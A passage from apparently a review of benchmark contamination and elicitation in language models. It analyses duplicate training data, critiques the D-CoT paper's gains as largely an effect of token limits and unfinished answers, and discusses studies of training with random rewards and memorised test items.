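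After ten passes, the contaminated models scored 13 to 17 points higher than the clean ones on the seen half. On the unseen half, they were ahead by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3 and 11.4 for Qwen3.5. The next table shows how accuracy on the unseen half changed.

| Model | Before training | Clean, 5 passes | Contaminated, 5 passes | Clean, 10 passes | Contaminated, 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
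| Olmo 3 7B | 49.8 | 57.4 | 56.5 | 51.0 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2 | 53.8 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 56.4 | 69.0 | 63.3 | 74.7 |

In Olmo 3, the effect appeared late. After five passes, the contaminated model was slightly behind the clean one on the unseen half and only 1.8 points ahead on the seen half, so a developer who stopped there would have noticed nothing. Between the fifth and tenth passes, the contaminated model gained 5.9 points, while the clean model lost 6.4 and fell almost back to the 50 percent expected from guessing between two suspects. More than half of the final 11.4-point gap therefore comes from the clean model getting worse. The contaminated model's final score is only 5.0 points above the clean model's score after five passes.

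The two Qwen models provide stronger evidence. Their clean runs kept improving, yet the contaminated runs scored higher than the clean ones on the unseen half at both checkpoints. Qwen3.5's contaminated run already led by 12.6 points after five passes.

All three final differences on the unseen half are statistically significant, with p-values of 0.037 for Olmo 3, below 0.001 for Qwen3 and 0.009 for Qwen3.5. The test compares the models question by question, so it accounts for differences between questions but not between training runs, and there was only one run of each kind per model. The fall in Olmo 3's clean run suggests that differences between runs can be large. An earlier version of the experiment, on Olmo 3 and Qwen3 only, gave mixed results. The contaminated Qwen3 model scored 52.0 on the unseen half, while the clean one scored 53.6 on the benchmark.

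Exact duplicates raised scores on the seen half to 99.2 percent for Qwen3 and 100 percent for Qwen3.5, so those models had probably memorised the answers. On the unseen half, both Qwen models scored about the same with exact duplicates as with semantic ones. For Olmo 3, semantic duplicates raised the score on the unseen half, but exact duplicates barely changed it (51.2 against 51.0 for the clean model). The difference between the two kinds in Olmo 3 has a p-value of 0.084, so it may be due to chance. If the difference is real, semantic duplicates are the more misleading kind of contamination, because they also inflate the scores that a developer might use as a clean comparison.

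The experiment's result is best read as an estimate for benchmarks whose problems are common on the web, or for developers whose synthetic data happens to imitate a benchmark. Its duplicate rate came from MBPP, whose simple exercises are unusually common in code. Duplicates of CodeForces problems are so much rarer that a set of 10,000 examples would almost certainly contain none, and MuSR's own rate in Olmo 3's data appears to be zero. The experiment also applied the MBPP rate to 125 stories at once, so that murder mysteries made up 5 percent of the training data, and then repeated them ten times.

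### Close items that are not duplicates

The closest non-duplicates gave no clear gain on any of the three benchmarks. If this holds generally, text on the same subject as a benchmark is fairly harmless unless it contains equivalent problems.

The MuSR result is limited evidence because even the nearest items had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, close to the bottom of the range where duplicates begin to appear on the programming benchmarks. The experiment shows that loosely related text doesn't help with MuSR, but not whether a new murder mystery built from a different tree of facts would. The gains on the unseen half suggest that such a story would help a great deal, even though it wouldn't duplicate any test item.

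MBPP is a better test because its neighbours in the training data really are similar. But Olmo 3 Instruct had already trained on the data these neighbours came from, so training on them again may add little, even if they helped the first time. A stronger experiment would use near neighbours that the starting model had not been trained on.

Training on the closest non-duplicates lowered accuracy on ZebraLogic from 36.9 to 22.9 percent. Most of these items were easier puzzles, so the model may have learned to expect short solutions, but Spiesberger and colleagues don't test this.

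### How far the results reach

Spiesberger and colleagues expect the data behind leading commercial models to contain more duplicates than Olmo 3's. Those datasets are larger, and developers increasingly have models rephrase existing text, which deliberately creates semantic duplicates. Olmo's pretraining data contains relatively little rephrased text. The search also left out the kind of synthetic data produced by reinforcement-learning environments. But the rate of duplicates may differ in a larger dataset, and nobody outside the companies can check. The researchers add that singling out Olmo 3 would be unfair, since they could find its contamination only because its developers were so open.

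The training experiments also have limits. They imitate contamination during fine-tuning, and the same duplicates might matter less if they appeared early in pretraining. The half-benchmark experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. A critic could say that so few weights can learn only a template, which would make any gain look shallow. Spiesberger and colleagues reply that they used LoRA in every condition, so the comparisons between conditions still hold. This doesn't fully answer the criticism, because a method that prevented general learning would keep the control scores flat in every condition. The jump on HumanEval is a better answer, since it shows that a model trained with LoRA can improve on a different benchmark.

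A more basic objection is that shallow generalization may not matter. Some researchers think developers should aim to cover all common tasks in training, so that models rarely face anything unfamiliar. On this view, a model that does well on programming exercises because it has seen thousands like them is just well trained. The usefulness of current models lends this objection some support.

Spiesberger and colleagues accept that this is a legitimate aim, but argue that anyone who adopts it should say so, because it departs from the standard framework, called empirical risk minimization, in which the test set has to be separate from the training data. They also doubt that even perfect interpolation between familiar examples would be as useful in practice as the ability to handle unfamiliar ones.

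The disagreement is partly about what a score is for. A company that wants a model to write routine Python functions can rely on a high MBPP score even if the training data was full of similar exercises, because its own tasks will be similar too. Someone who wants to know how the model will handle a new kind of problem can't rely on that score.

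## Why train on domains unrelated to the benchmark?

Filters search existing training data for duplicates of test items, but they miss many. A developer can instead make duplicates unlikely from the start by training a model on subjects far from the benchmark's. For example, a developer might train one on plans for running a warehouse to improve its answers to physics questions.

The approach also promises a simple explanation of any gain:

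1. The training data contains nothing specific to the benchmark: no test items, duplicates, source material or problems built on the same pattern.
2. The model scored higher after training on this data.
3. So the gain did not come from benchmark content in this data.
4. A gain that did not come from such content must come from the way the model reasons.
5. So the gain is a reasoning gain.

Claim 3 holds if claim 1 is true. Claim 4 needs separate support, because elicitation and changes in answer format or length can also raise a score. Elicitation may draw on knowledge of the benchmark, since *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found base models that reproduce complete benchmark questions and reference answers.

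Ubukata makes this argument explicitly for D-CoT, short for Disciplined Chain-of-Thought, and reports enough detail to test it.

### How D-CoT works

D-CoT is meant to stop small models from "overthinking". Large models often reason at length before answering, and developers train small models to imitate them. The small models then tend to drift, repeat themselves or keep recalculating after finding the right answer.

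Ubukata explains the harm with a simple model of errors. If each of a solution's n steps is right with probability p, the whole solution is right with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.98, a 20-step solution succeeds 67 percent of the time and a 60-step solution 30 percent. Small models make more errors per step, so long reasoning should hurt them more.

The remedy is to teach the model to organise its reasoning with three control tags. TEMP_LOW marks passages for checking facts and listing constraints, TEMP_MID ordinary calculation, and TEMP_HIGH the search for creative solutions or other points of view. The tags are named after temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Their order depends on the task, so a compliance problem, for instance, might start with the legal constraints.

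At first Ubukata asked a teacher model, Qwen3-235B, for worked reasoning on topics like those in MMLU-Pro and GPQA. The teacher reproduced material close to the benchmarks. Ubukata calls the contamination significant but gives no figures for it, and switched to seven practical domains that academic tests rarely cover:

- keeping outdated computer systems running
- office politics
- do-it-yourself repairs and building
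- moving goods through supply chains
- complying with regulations
- responding to cyberattacks
- rescuing events that go wrong

Ubukata defined 119 scenarios in these domains, five kinds of request (such as an emergency response or a risk analysis), and 31 kinds of mistake, then sampled 5,181 of the 119 × 5 × 31 = 18,445 possible combinations. In one scenario, rain starts to fall on an outdoor wedding with 200 guests and no umbrellas. In another, everyone is locked out of the root account on an old production server.

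For each sample, the teacher wrote a request, a good response and a flawed one, with a plan before each response. The plans explain where to use each tag and why. The flawed responses are competent except for one serious mistake, such as inventing a regulation, brainstorming before establishing the facts, or sending people near live power lines. In some, the mistake is leaving out the tags.

Ubukata then applied the 0.55 similarity cut-off, along with a 13-gram overlap check, which left 5,079 samples.

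### Training on pairs of responses

Ubukata started with Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters that can reason in a separate block before answering. Ubukata put the plans in that block, so training replaces Qwen3's long, open-ended reasoning with a short plan followed by an organised response.

The training method was Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO), which teaches a model to imitate the good response and also to prefer it to the flawed one. Let P be the typical probability per token (the geometric mean) that the model assigns to a response. The odds of the response are P / (1 − P), and training minimises

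loss = −log P(good) − 0.1 × log σ(log [odds(good) / odds(flawed)])

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). If the model assigns both responses a typical probability of 0.5, the imitation term is 0.69 and the preference term is 0.07. In this example nearly all of the loss comes from imitation, and a model that imitates a response also learns its length and layout.

The good responses were short compared with the starting model's responses on GPQA-Diamond, which averaged 5,875 tokens. Ubukata published the pairs in *D-CoT-datasets* on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, under the username gitpullpull. The file is 46.6 MB, or roughly 9,000 characters per pair, which is about 2,300 tokens at four characters per token. The good plan and response together probably account for about 1,000 of those tokens.

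Ubukata also found in preliminary experiments that plain fine-tuning on good responses made the model worse in general. The paper does not include scores from those experiments.

### How unrelated the domains are

GPQA-Diamond consists of very hard questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Training examples about rained-out weddings and locked servers have almost nothing to do with these questions, which fits the low similarity scores. Claim 1 is therefore quite plausible for GPQA-Diamond.

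It is less clear for MMLU-Pro, where the similarity scores are higher. According to Wenhu Chen's slides on the benchmark, its 12,032 questions include 1,101 on law, 969 on engineering and 789 on business. These three subjects make up 24 percent of the test, and Ubukata's domains include the related areas of regulatory compliance, DIY engineering and supply chain logistics.

The shared labels make the overlap look larger than it is. All the law questions come from the older MMLU benchmark, which drew heavily on practice questions for the US bar exam. Most of the engineering questions are new, and the new questions came from science websites, a collection of theorem problems and college science exams. A training sample about a rusted lawnmower bolt does little to help a model answer questions like these.

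Some samples do come closer to the benchmark. In one compliance scenario, a company discovers 12 hours before announcing its results that it has overstated revenue by $4.2 million, because it recorded sales before confirming delivery. An accounting question could test the rule it broke. The good response may state that rule correctly, and a model could learn it from that response without seeing a test item.

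Knowledge of this kind is unlikely to explain most of the gain. D-CoT answered about 1,090 more MMLU-Pro questions correctly than the starting model. If all of those were in law, engineering and business, accuracy in the three subjects would have risen by 38 points. A more plausible rise of 10 points there would add only 2.4 points to the overall score. Scores by subject would settle the question, but Ubukata reports only the total.

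### The headline results

Ubukata tested the starting model and the trained model with a standard and a custom prompt, and with fixed and dynamic temperatures. Only the custom prompt calls for the control tags. The fixed temperature is 0.6. With a dynamic temperature, the software lowers it to 0.3 when the model writes the fact-checking tag, raises it to 0.8 for the creative tag, and returns it to 0.6 for ordinary calculation. The table gives accuracy in percent and average response length in tokens.

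| Model | Prompt | Temperature | MMLU-Pro | Tokens | GPQA-Diamond | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Standard | Fixed | 55.66 | 1,742 | 43.03 | 5,875 |
| Starting model | Custom | Fixed | 58.24 | 1,595 | 45.05 | 5,539 |
| Starting model | Custom | Dynamic | 57.64 | 1,600 | 45.05 | 5,539 |
| D-CoT | Standard | Fixed | 64.73 | 1,496 | 52.82 | 2,772 |
| D-CoT | Custom | Fixed | 62.92 | 1,199 | 51.41 | 2,073 |
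| D-CoT | Custom | Dynamic | 63.43 | 1,202 | 52.93 | 2,153 |

Scores rose from 55.66 to 64.73 percent on MMLU-Pro and from 43.03 to 52.93 percent on GPQA-Diamond. The rise on MMLU-Pro is too large to be chance, because the standard error of a score there is less than half a point. Responses also became much shorter, by 63 percent on GPQA-Diamond in the best-scoring condition.

Ubukata attributes the gains to the structure of the reasoning, arguing that gathering constraints, exploring options and then calculating are useful steps in any subject, and that overthinking is a problem in every subject. The trained model did best on MMLU-Pro without the custom prompt, which Ubukata takes as a sign that it had learned the structure and no longer needed the tags. The result would be the same if the tags had never mattered and the model had only learned to write shorter responses.

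### Missing answers on GPQA-Diamond

Ubukata limited responses on GPQA-Diamond to 8,196 tokens. The null rate, the share of responses with no valid answer, was 30.91 percent for the starting model and 3.54 percent for D-CoT in the best-scoring condition.

Each model went through the 198 questions five times, which makes 990 responses. The percentages convert to these counts:

| Result | Starting model | D-CoT | Change |
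|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 426 | 524 | +98 |
| Wrong | 258 | 431 | +173 |
| No valid answer | 306 | 35 | −271 |

D-CoT produced 271 more valid answers than the starting model, with 98 more correct answers and 173 more wrong ones. Correct answers made up only 36 percent of this net increase, compared with the 25 percent expected from random guessing on a four-choice test.

Ubukata anticipated this objection and corrected the scores by treating each null as a random guess:

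corrected score = accuracy + 0.25 × null rate

For the starting model, this gives 43.03 + 0.25 × 30.91 = 50.76 percent, as Ubukata reports. For D-CoT, it gives 52.93 + 0.25 × 3.54 = 53.82 percent, but the printed score is 54.47. One other printed score, 53.27, should be 51.87. The next table uses the recomputed percentages. It leaves out the starting model at dynamic temperature, whose GPQA-Diamond results match those at fixed temperature.

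| Model | Prompt and temperature | Null rate | Corrected score | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Standard, fixed | 30.91 | 50.76 | 62.3 |
| Starting model | Custom, fixed | 24.44 | 51.16 | 59.6 |
| D-CoT | Standard, fixed | 4.24 | 53.88 | 55.2 |
| D-CoT | Custom, fixed | 1.82 | 51.87 | 52.4 |
| D-CoT | Custom, dynamic | 3.54 | 53.82 | 54.9 |

The headline gain shrinks from 9.9 points to about 3. When both models use the custom prompt and a fixed temperature, it is only 0.7 points, or about seven responses out of 990. Ubukata argues that the gain is not merely a result of fewer nulls, because the corrected scores still favour D-CoT. They do in every matched comparison, but a difference of seven responses is no evidence of better reasoning.

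Accuracy among the answered questions fell from about 62 to 55 percent. This could happen without D-CoT making the model worse, because the questions that the starting model failed to finish were probably harder than the rest. If D-CoT solved everything the starting model had solved, it needed to get only 32 percent of those unfinished questions right to reach its score. A model with the same ability could do that if it stopped reasoning in time to answer more often.

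### What an unfinished response is worth

The correction also assumes that a model halfway through a problem knows no more than someone guessing at random. If an unfinished response deserves more than 25 percent credit, the correction is unfair to the starting model, which had far more of them. The two models draw level when

43.03 + 0.3091c = 52.93 + 0.0354c

where c is the credit in percent. This gives c = 36 percent. With the custom prompt and fixed temperature for both, they draw level at 28 percent. Above those values, the untrained model comes out ahead.

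In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how often a model can answer correctly from unfinished reasoning, using the same starting model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On 157 of the problems, the model was still reasoning when it reached 4,096 tokens. They gave the unfinished reasoning back to the model and asked for a final answer, which was right 51.6 percent of the time. These problems have no answer options, so guessing would rarely succeed. The figure for GPQA-Diamond could be lower, since its questions are harder, but it would have to be close to the accuracy of pure guessing for the correction to be fair.

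### The same model with more room

If unfinished responses explain the gain, an untrained Qwen3-8B should improve when it has enough tokens to finish. *SwiReasoning* (2025) reports the model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond under a range of token limits, along with its average response length, though for a different purpose. The next table shows these measurements beside Ubukata's results.

| Qwen3-8B | Average tokens | GPQA-Diamond accuracy |
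|---|---|---|
| Untrained, *SwiReasoning* | 2,861 | 10.61% |
| Untrained, *SwiReasoning* | 4,972 | 33.33% |
| Untrained, Ubukata | 5,875 | 43.03% |
| Untrained, *SwiReasoning* | 7,570 | 55.56% |
| Untrained, *SwiReasoning* | 8,123 | 59.60% |
| Untrained, with the *SwiReasoning* controller | 2,117 | 46.96% |
| D-CoT, Ubukata | 2,153 | 52.93% |

With enough tokens, the untrained model scored 59.60 percent, higher than D-CoT in any condition. Ubukata's baseline is also about what we would expect under a tight token limit, since interpolating linearly between the neighbouring *SwiReasoning* results gives 41 percent at 5,875 tokens. The two sets of experiments may differ in their prompts and answer extraction, so small differences between their results mean little. But the untrained model could clearly score far above 43 percent.

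This also counts against the simple model of errors, at least on this benchmark. If every extra step risked ruining the solution, the untrained model's long responses should have been less accurate than D-CoT's short ones.

D-CoT compares better when responses have to be short. With a limit of around 2,000 tokens, an untrained model without guidance rarely finishes, while D-CoT gets more than half the questions right. That would be very useful to a company that pays for every token.

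Even there, much of the improvement is possible without training. The *SwiReasoning* controller alternates between reasoning in words and passing internal vectors forward without converting them to words. It also limits the number of switches and prompts the model to conclude. With this controller, the untrained model scored 46.96 percent, and its outputs were almost the same length as D-CoT's. D-CoT still scored 6 points higher, which could reflect better reasoning, but a single run on 198 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

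A smaller test shows how much a score can rise just because a model gives an answer. Under a limit of 1,024 tokens, the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 0 percent on GPQA-Diamond. A version of the controller without the internal vectors, which mainly made the model finish its response, raised the score to 26.26 percent, hardly better than guessing, with responses of about the same length.

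### A known weakness of the starting model

Other researchers have had similar trouble with the Qwen3 family. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that the four-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and its successor sometimes never stopped reasoning. Without a limit, these models scored near zero, so the Mellum2 developers forced them to stop after 32,000 tokens. They suspect that the smallest models had too little reinforcement learning on their own outputs, since larger ones in the same families stopped more reliably. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) reports that turning on Qwen3's reasoning lowered scores on three of six datasets, mostly because the model reached the token limit without answering.

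A weakness like this affects scores on every benchmark with a tight limit, whatever its subject. Training that fixes it should raise scores on physics questions even if the training data is about weddings. Gains across many subjects are therefore not evidence that D-CoT taught the model a general method of reasoning.

Nie and colleagues describe the effect of a limit with a formula. If a share F of responses finish within the limit, a share A of those are correct, and a share B of the unfinished ones are counted as correct anyway, then

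accuracy = F × A + (1 − F) × B

On GSM8K with a limit of 512 tokens, 37.4 percent of Qwen3-8B's responses finished, and 99.0 percent of those were correct. For unfinished responses, the grading program often took the last number in the text as the answer, and 31.8 percent of these responses were marked correct. The overall accuracy was therefore 0.374 × 99.0 + 0.626 × 31.8 = 56.9 percent. If training raised the share of finished responses to 90 percent, overall accuracy would rise to 92 percent, even if finished and unfinished responses were each no more accurate than before.

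Better models can even look worse when their output length is limited. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 18.4 percent on GSM8K at 512 tokens because it wrote longer solutions and almost never finished them. With its reasoning block switched off, it scored 95.5 percent.

### The gain on MMLU-Pro

MMLU-Pro shows a larger gain than the corrected GPQA-Diamond scores, and it has about 60 times as many questions. It would be the better evidence for D-CoT if the paper gave its null rates. Ubukata limited responses on MMLU-Pro to 2,048 tokens, and the starting model's responses averaged 1,742, so many must have reached the limit. If the finished responses averaged 1,650 tokens, for example, then 23 percent of all responses reached it, and a lower average would mean a higher share.

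That could be enough to explain the whole gain. Suppose 23 percent of the starting model's responses had no answer, and the model would have solved 40 percent of those questions with more room. Its score would have risen by 9.2 points, slightly more than the gain Ubukata reports. If the model could only have guessed among the ten options, the rise would have been 2.3 points. Working out the actual effect would require the null rate and the share of unfinished problems the model could have solved, and both are missing.

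Results from MATH-500 suggest that a 2,048-token limit can have a large effect. At that limit, Nie and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B solved 54.8 percent of the problems with its reasoning block and 68.4 percent without it, a gain of 13.6 points with no training. At 4,096 tokens, the model did better with reasoning (71.0 percent) than without (68.6 percent). Ubukata's baseline on MMLU-Pro may therefore be Qwen3-8B in the worse of its two modes for such a short limit.

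Part of the gain also comes from the custom prompt, which alone raised the starting model's score from 55.66 to 58.24 percent. When both models use that prompt and a fixed temperature, D-CoT's lead on MMLU-Pro is 4.7 points instead of 9.1.

One of Ubukata's examples fits the length explanation. An MMLU-Pro question asks about the value of a promissory note (a written promise to pay) that a bank buys before it is due. The starting model could already solve this problem, but after finding the correct answer it kept recalculating until it ran out of tokens, and it got no credit. D-CoT checked once whether the discount applied to the note's value at maturity or to its face value, and then answered.

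Whether stopping counts as reasoning depends partly on the definition. A person who recognises that a calculation is finished is arguably thinking better than one who repeats it ten times, and the single, focused check Ubukata describes sounds like real progress. But a generous limit should separate the two explanations, because it would remove the benefit of finishing in time and leave any benefit of working through problems better. On GPQA-Diamond, the untrained model's 59.60 percent suggests that little or none of D-CoT's lead would remain.

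### The comparisons that are missing

These experiments compare D-CoT only with the untrained model. An easy way to make that comparison fairer is to stop both models at the same point and prompt each for an answer. *ThinkBit* (2026) did this with compressed versions of the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 on MATH-500. When the models had to finish on their own within 32,000 tokens, one scored 39.0 percent and another 27.8 percent. When *ThinkBit* stopped both after 16,000 tokens of reasoning and prompted them for an answer, they scored 41.0 and 41.4 percent, so the first model's 11-point lead had come entirely from finishing more often.

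Forced answers would show how much of D-CoT's gain comes from finishing, but not what the control tags contribute. To test the tags, Ubukata would need to train a second model on the same scenarios without them, using good responses of the same length. The flawed responses would have to change too, because some are flawed only in their use of tags. If this second model scored as high as D-CoT, the tags would be unnecessary, and short responses would be the simplest explanation for the gain. If D-CoT scored clearly higher at equal length and null rates, that would be the first good evidence that the structure itself helps.

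## Can training on unrelated data still draw on leaked benchmark content?

A similarity check compares new training data with a benchmark, but the starting model may already have been trained on test items, and the teacher model that wrote the new data may have been trained on the benchmark too. In either case, leaked content could raise the score even if the new data is clean and unrelated to the benchmark.

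### Training with random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that a score can rise sharply when training provides almost no new information. The researchers applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model. For each question, this training compares a group of the model's answers and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The researchers tried rewarding correct answers, but also tried other rules, including assigning rewards by coin toss. They tested the resulting models on MATH-500, where the starting model scored 49.4 percent.

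| What earned a reward | Rise on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer, using only questions where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey research on faulty rewards and describe a measure of how much a reward can teach:

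J = 1 − (share of wrong answers rewarded) − (share of correct answers not rewarded)

J is 1 for a perfect reward and 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for a reward set by a fair coin flip, so a model trained on coin flips should drift without learning. The 21.4 points must therefore have come mostly from something the starting model already had.

The same treatment nearly always failed on Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, so Qwen seems to have had something they lacked. This could have been stored answers to MATH-500 or a skill that Qwen was not fully using.

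### Completing half a question

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the first possibility by giving models only the beginning of each test question. One MATH-500 problem is to find how many whole numbers n above 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word and answered it correctly. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a different question.

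The next table gives the percentage of questions that each model completed exactly from the first 60 percent of the text.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC (83 problems) | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0 | 0 |

The Qwen model failed on the two newest sets, as we would expect if it had seen the older problems in training. Mathematical skill would not let a model guess the exact wording of half the questions in a test.

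Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6 percent of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4 percent for Llama. This doesn't prove that it had stored the answers, because a model could recall the rest of a question and then solve it. For example, after reciting the question about 2²⁴, a model can work out that n must divide 24, which has seven divisors above 1. Wu and colleagues found coherent worked solutions in the responses and suspect that the training data contained solutions as well as questions, but a capable model could also have produced those solutions itself.

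### Newly generated arithmetic

If random rewards mainly bring out stored answers, they should help little on new problems. Shao and colleagues' AIME results fit this prediction. Random rewards raised the score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, written after the models' training data ended, the alternative rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. But each set has only 30 problems, so 10 points is about three problems.

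Wu and colleagues created a larger test called RandomCalculation. A program generates arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps, such as

45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81²

which equals about 8,586.0004. Models rarely get every decimal place right, so Wu and colleagues gave partial credit. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the reward for an answer a when the correct value is b is

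r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

An answer of 8,587 would earn about 0.5, because it is off by almost 1 but very close in proportion.

The experimenters trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these problems and tested it on 300 others, separately for 5-step and 10-step expressions. With correct rewards, it improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on 5-step expressions, which faded on 10-step ones. When they inverted the rewards, performance collapsed.

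Wu and colleagues conclude that leaked test items explain the gains on MATH-500. Their evidence supports this, but the two experiments differ in more than leakage. The arithmetic experiment tested long decimal calculations instead of competition mathematics, and it trained the model on arithmetic instead of general mathematics questions. Random rewards might fail on arithmetic because the model has no better method for training to bring out.

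The prompt format also explains some of the rise in scores. The Qwen starting model scored much lower when Wu and colleagues put the questions in its official chat template, which it had not learned to use. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought the model back to the score it had without the template.

### Can random rewards bring out a skill?

One explanation for the gains is "clipping", which training software usually applies to stop updates from pushing a token further once its probability has changed by more than 20 percent. A token with probability 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6. For a token with probability 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, above the maximum possible probability of 1. Clipping therefore never stops the most likely tokens from becoming more likely, and over many random updates it could strengthen whatever the model already tends to write.

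Shao and colleagues, in the 2026 revision of their paper, give clipping as the main explanation for the gains from random rewards. Chen, Li and colleagues dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). They found that clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of Qwen's tokens, and that random rewards often helped more without it. Shao and colleagues had found no comparable gain in their main runs without clipping, though they also reported that scores in such runs can rise or fall by chance.

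Chen and colleagues also argue that contamination can't explain the gains. A version of Llama 3.1 8B that had already trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs improved from 65.6 to 76.6 percent on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training with random rewards and no clipping, before training became unstable. This shows that the effect isn't limited to Qwen, but it is weak evidence against contamination because they acknowledge that both the base model and DeepSeek-R1 show signs of contamination on MATH-500.

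Their theory leaves part of the puzzle unsolved. Suppose a model writes G answers to a question, of which n are correct. They calculate that random rewards cost the correct answers an average learning signal of

n(G − n) / G

With 16 answers, this loss is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are correct, so random rewards do less damage to a strong model. But the signal from accurate rewards would have been the same size as this loss, so random rewards leave no signal on average. The formula therefore doesn't explain why a strong model improves.

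*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for elicited skill. The study used newly generated arithmetic word problems, which could not have leaked word for word, to test versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its training.

One experiment replaced the training questions with random tokens. The prompt still included instructions to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line, and the rewards were also random. Accuracy on real problems started at 20.5 percent and reached 68.5 percent in the best of 32 runs. When the prompt contained only random tokens, accuracy never rose above 23 percent.

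This is an extreme case of training on unrelated data. The questions had no subject, so a similarity filter would have found no matches, yet the score more than tripled in the best run. The instruction to reason through a maths problem was apparently enough to bring out a skill the model already had.

The best run overstates the typical effect, because choosing it requires knowing the correct answers. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues took two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of pretraining and one from early in midtraining, and trained both on identical responses with identical random rewards. Each row of the table covers 16 runs.

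| Source of the responses | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain, in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Early midtraining | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Early midtraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Early midtraining | Early midtraining | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from both sets of responses, so the result depends on what the starting model had learned. In midtraining, that model may have learned arithmetic reasoning in general, or only the pattern of school word problems. In the second case, distributional contamination could contribute to the gains even though every test problem is new.

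### Telling a skill from a stored answer

Elicitation can mean bringing out an existing skill or a memorised answer. A model that starts checking its arithmetic should do better on new problems, while one that starts retrieving leaked answers improves only on the leaked test.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B shows signs of both. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65 percent of its MATH-500 responses, although it had no way to run the code. Shao and colleagues found that it answered correctly in 60.9 percent of the responses with code and 28.0 percent of those without. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of responses with code to 95.6 percent.

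Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points without any training, which is 70 percent of the gain from random rewards. The model also stayed accurate when the numbers in familiar problems changed, which it could not have done by recalling memorised answers. Working in code therefore seems to be a real skill, though possibly a narrow one, because the model stopped using code when the same problems were reworded with a different story.

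Code use doesn't fully explain the gains. When Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from responses containing code, training on wrong answers still raised the MATH-500 score as much as before. They suggest that training also brought out other useful behaviors, such as less repetition.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for stored answers inside the same model. They identified neurons in its middle layers that seemed to trigger retrieval, and trained a probe to recognise questions likely to activate them. They weakened these neurons whenever the probe gave a question a high score.

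The tested version of the model was trained with spurious rewards, which can be random, wrong or format-only. On the 128 MATH-500 questions that the model got right only after this training, the probe fired 79 times. Weakening the neurons made 19 of the 128 answers wrong again. The probe never fired on AIME 2025 or the 100 questions from LiveMathBench, where accuracy stayed the same.

This is good evidence that some of the gain depended on stored content, but 109 of the answers stayed correct after the intervention. The model may have retrieved some of those by another route, or solved them by reasoning. Yan and colleagues treated every question on a contaminated benchmark as leaked if the model's answer changed from wrong to right, which assumes much of what they needed to show. They also counted MinervaMath as contaminated, although Qwen could complete only 0.4 percent of its questions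 in tests by Wu and colleagues.

On LiveMathBench, Yan and colleagues saw a small improvement on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. They suggest that this came from better formatting and existing skills. A single training run can therefore bring out memorized answers on an old benchmark and modest existing skills on a new one.

### Problems the starting model could already solve

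Reinforcement learning with correct rewards can also work largely through elicitation. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) identified 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen mathematics model got wrong before training and right afterwards. They then had the starting model try each problem 64 times, with some randomness in its word choice.

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
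|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share solved at least once | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The starting model solved all 29 problems at least once. On average, its attempts succeeded almost a quarter of the time, so training made it more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve. With only 29 problems, the true share that the starting model could not solve could still be as high as about 10 percent.

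Repeated sampling doesn't show where the correct answers came from. A model that has partly memorised an answer might produce it in only some attempts, just as a model with an unreliable skill would. Du and colleagues found that the model could solve the problems in some attempts, but they didn't establish whether GSM8K had leaked.

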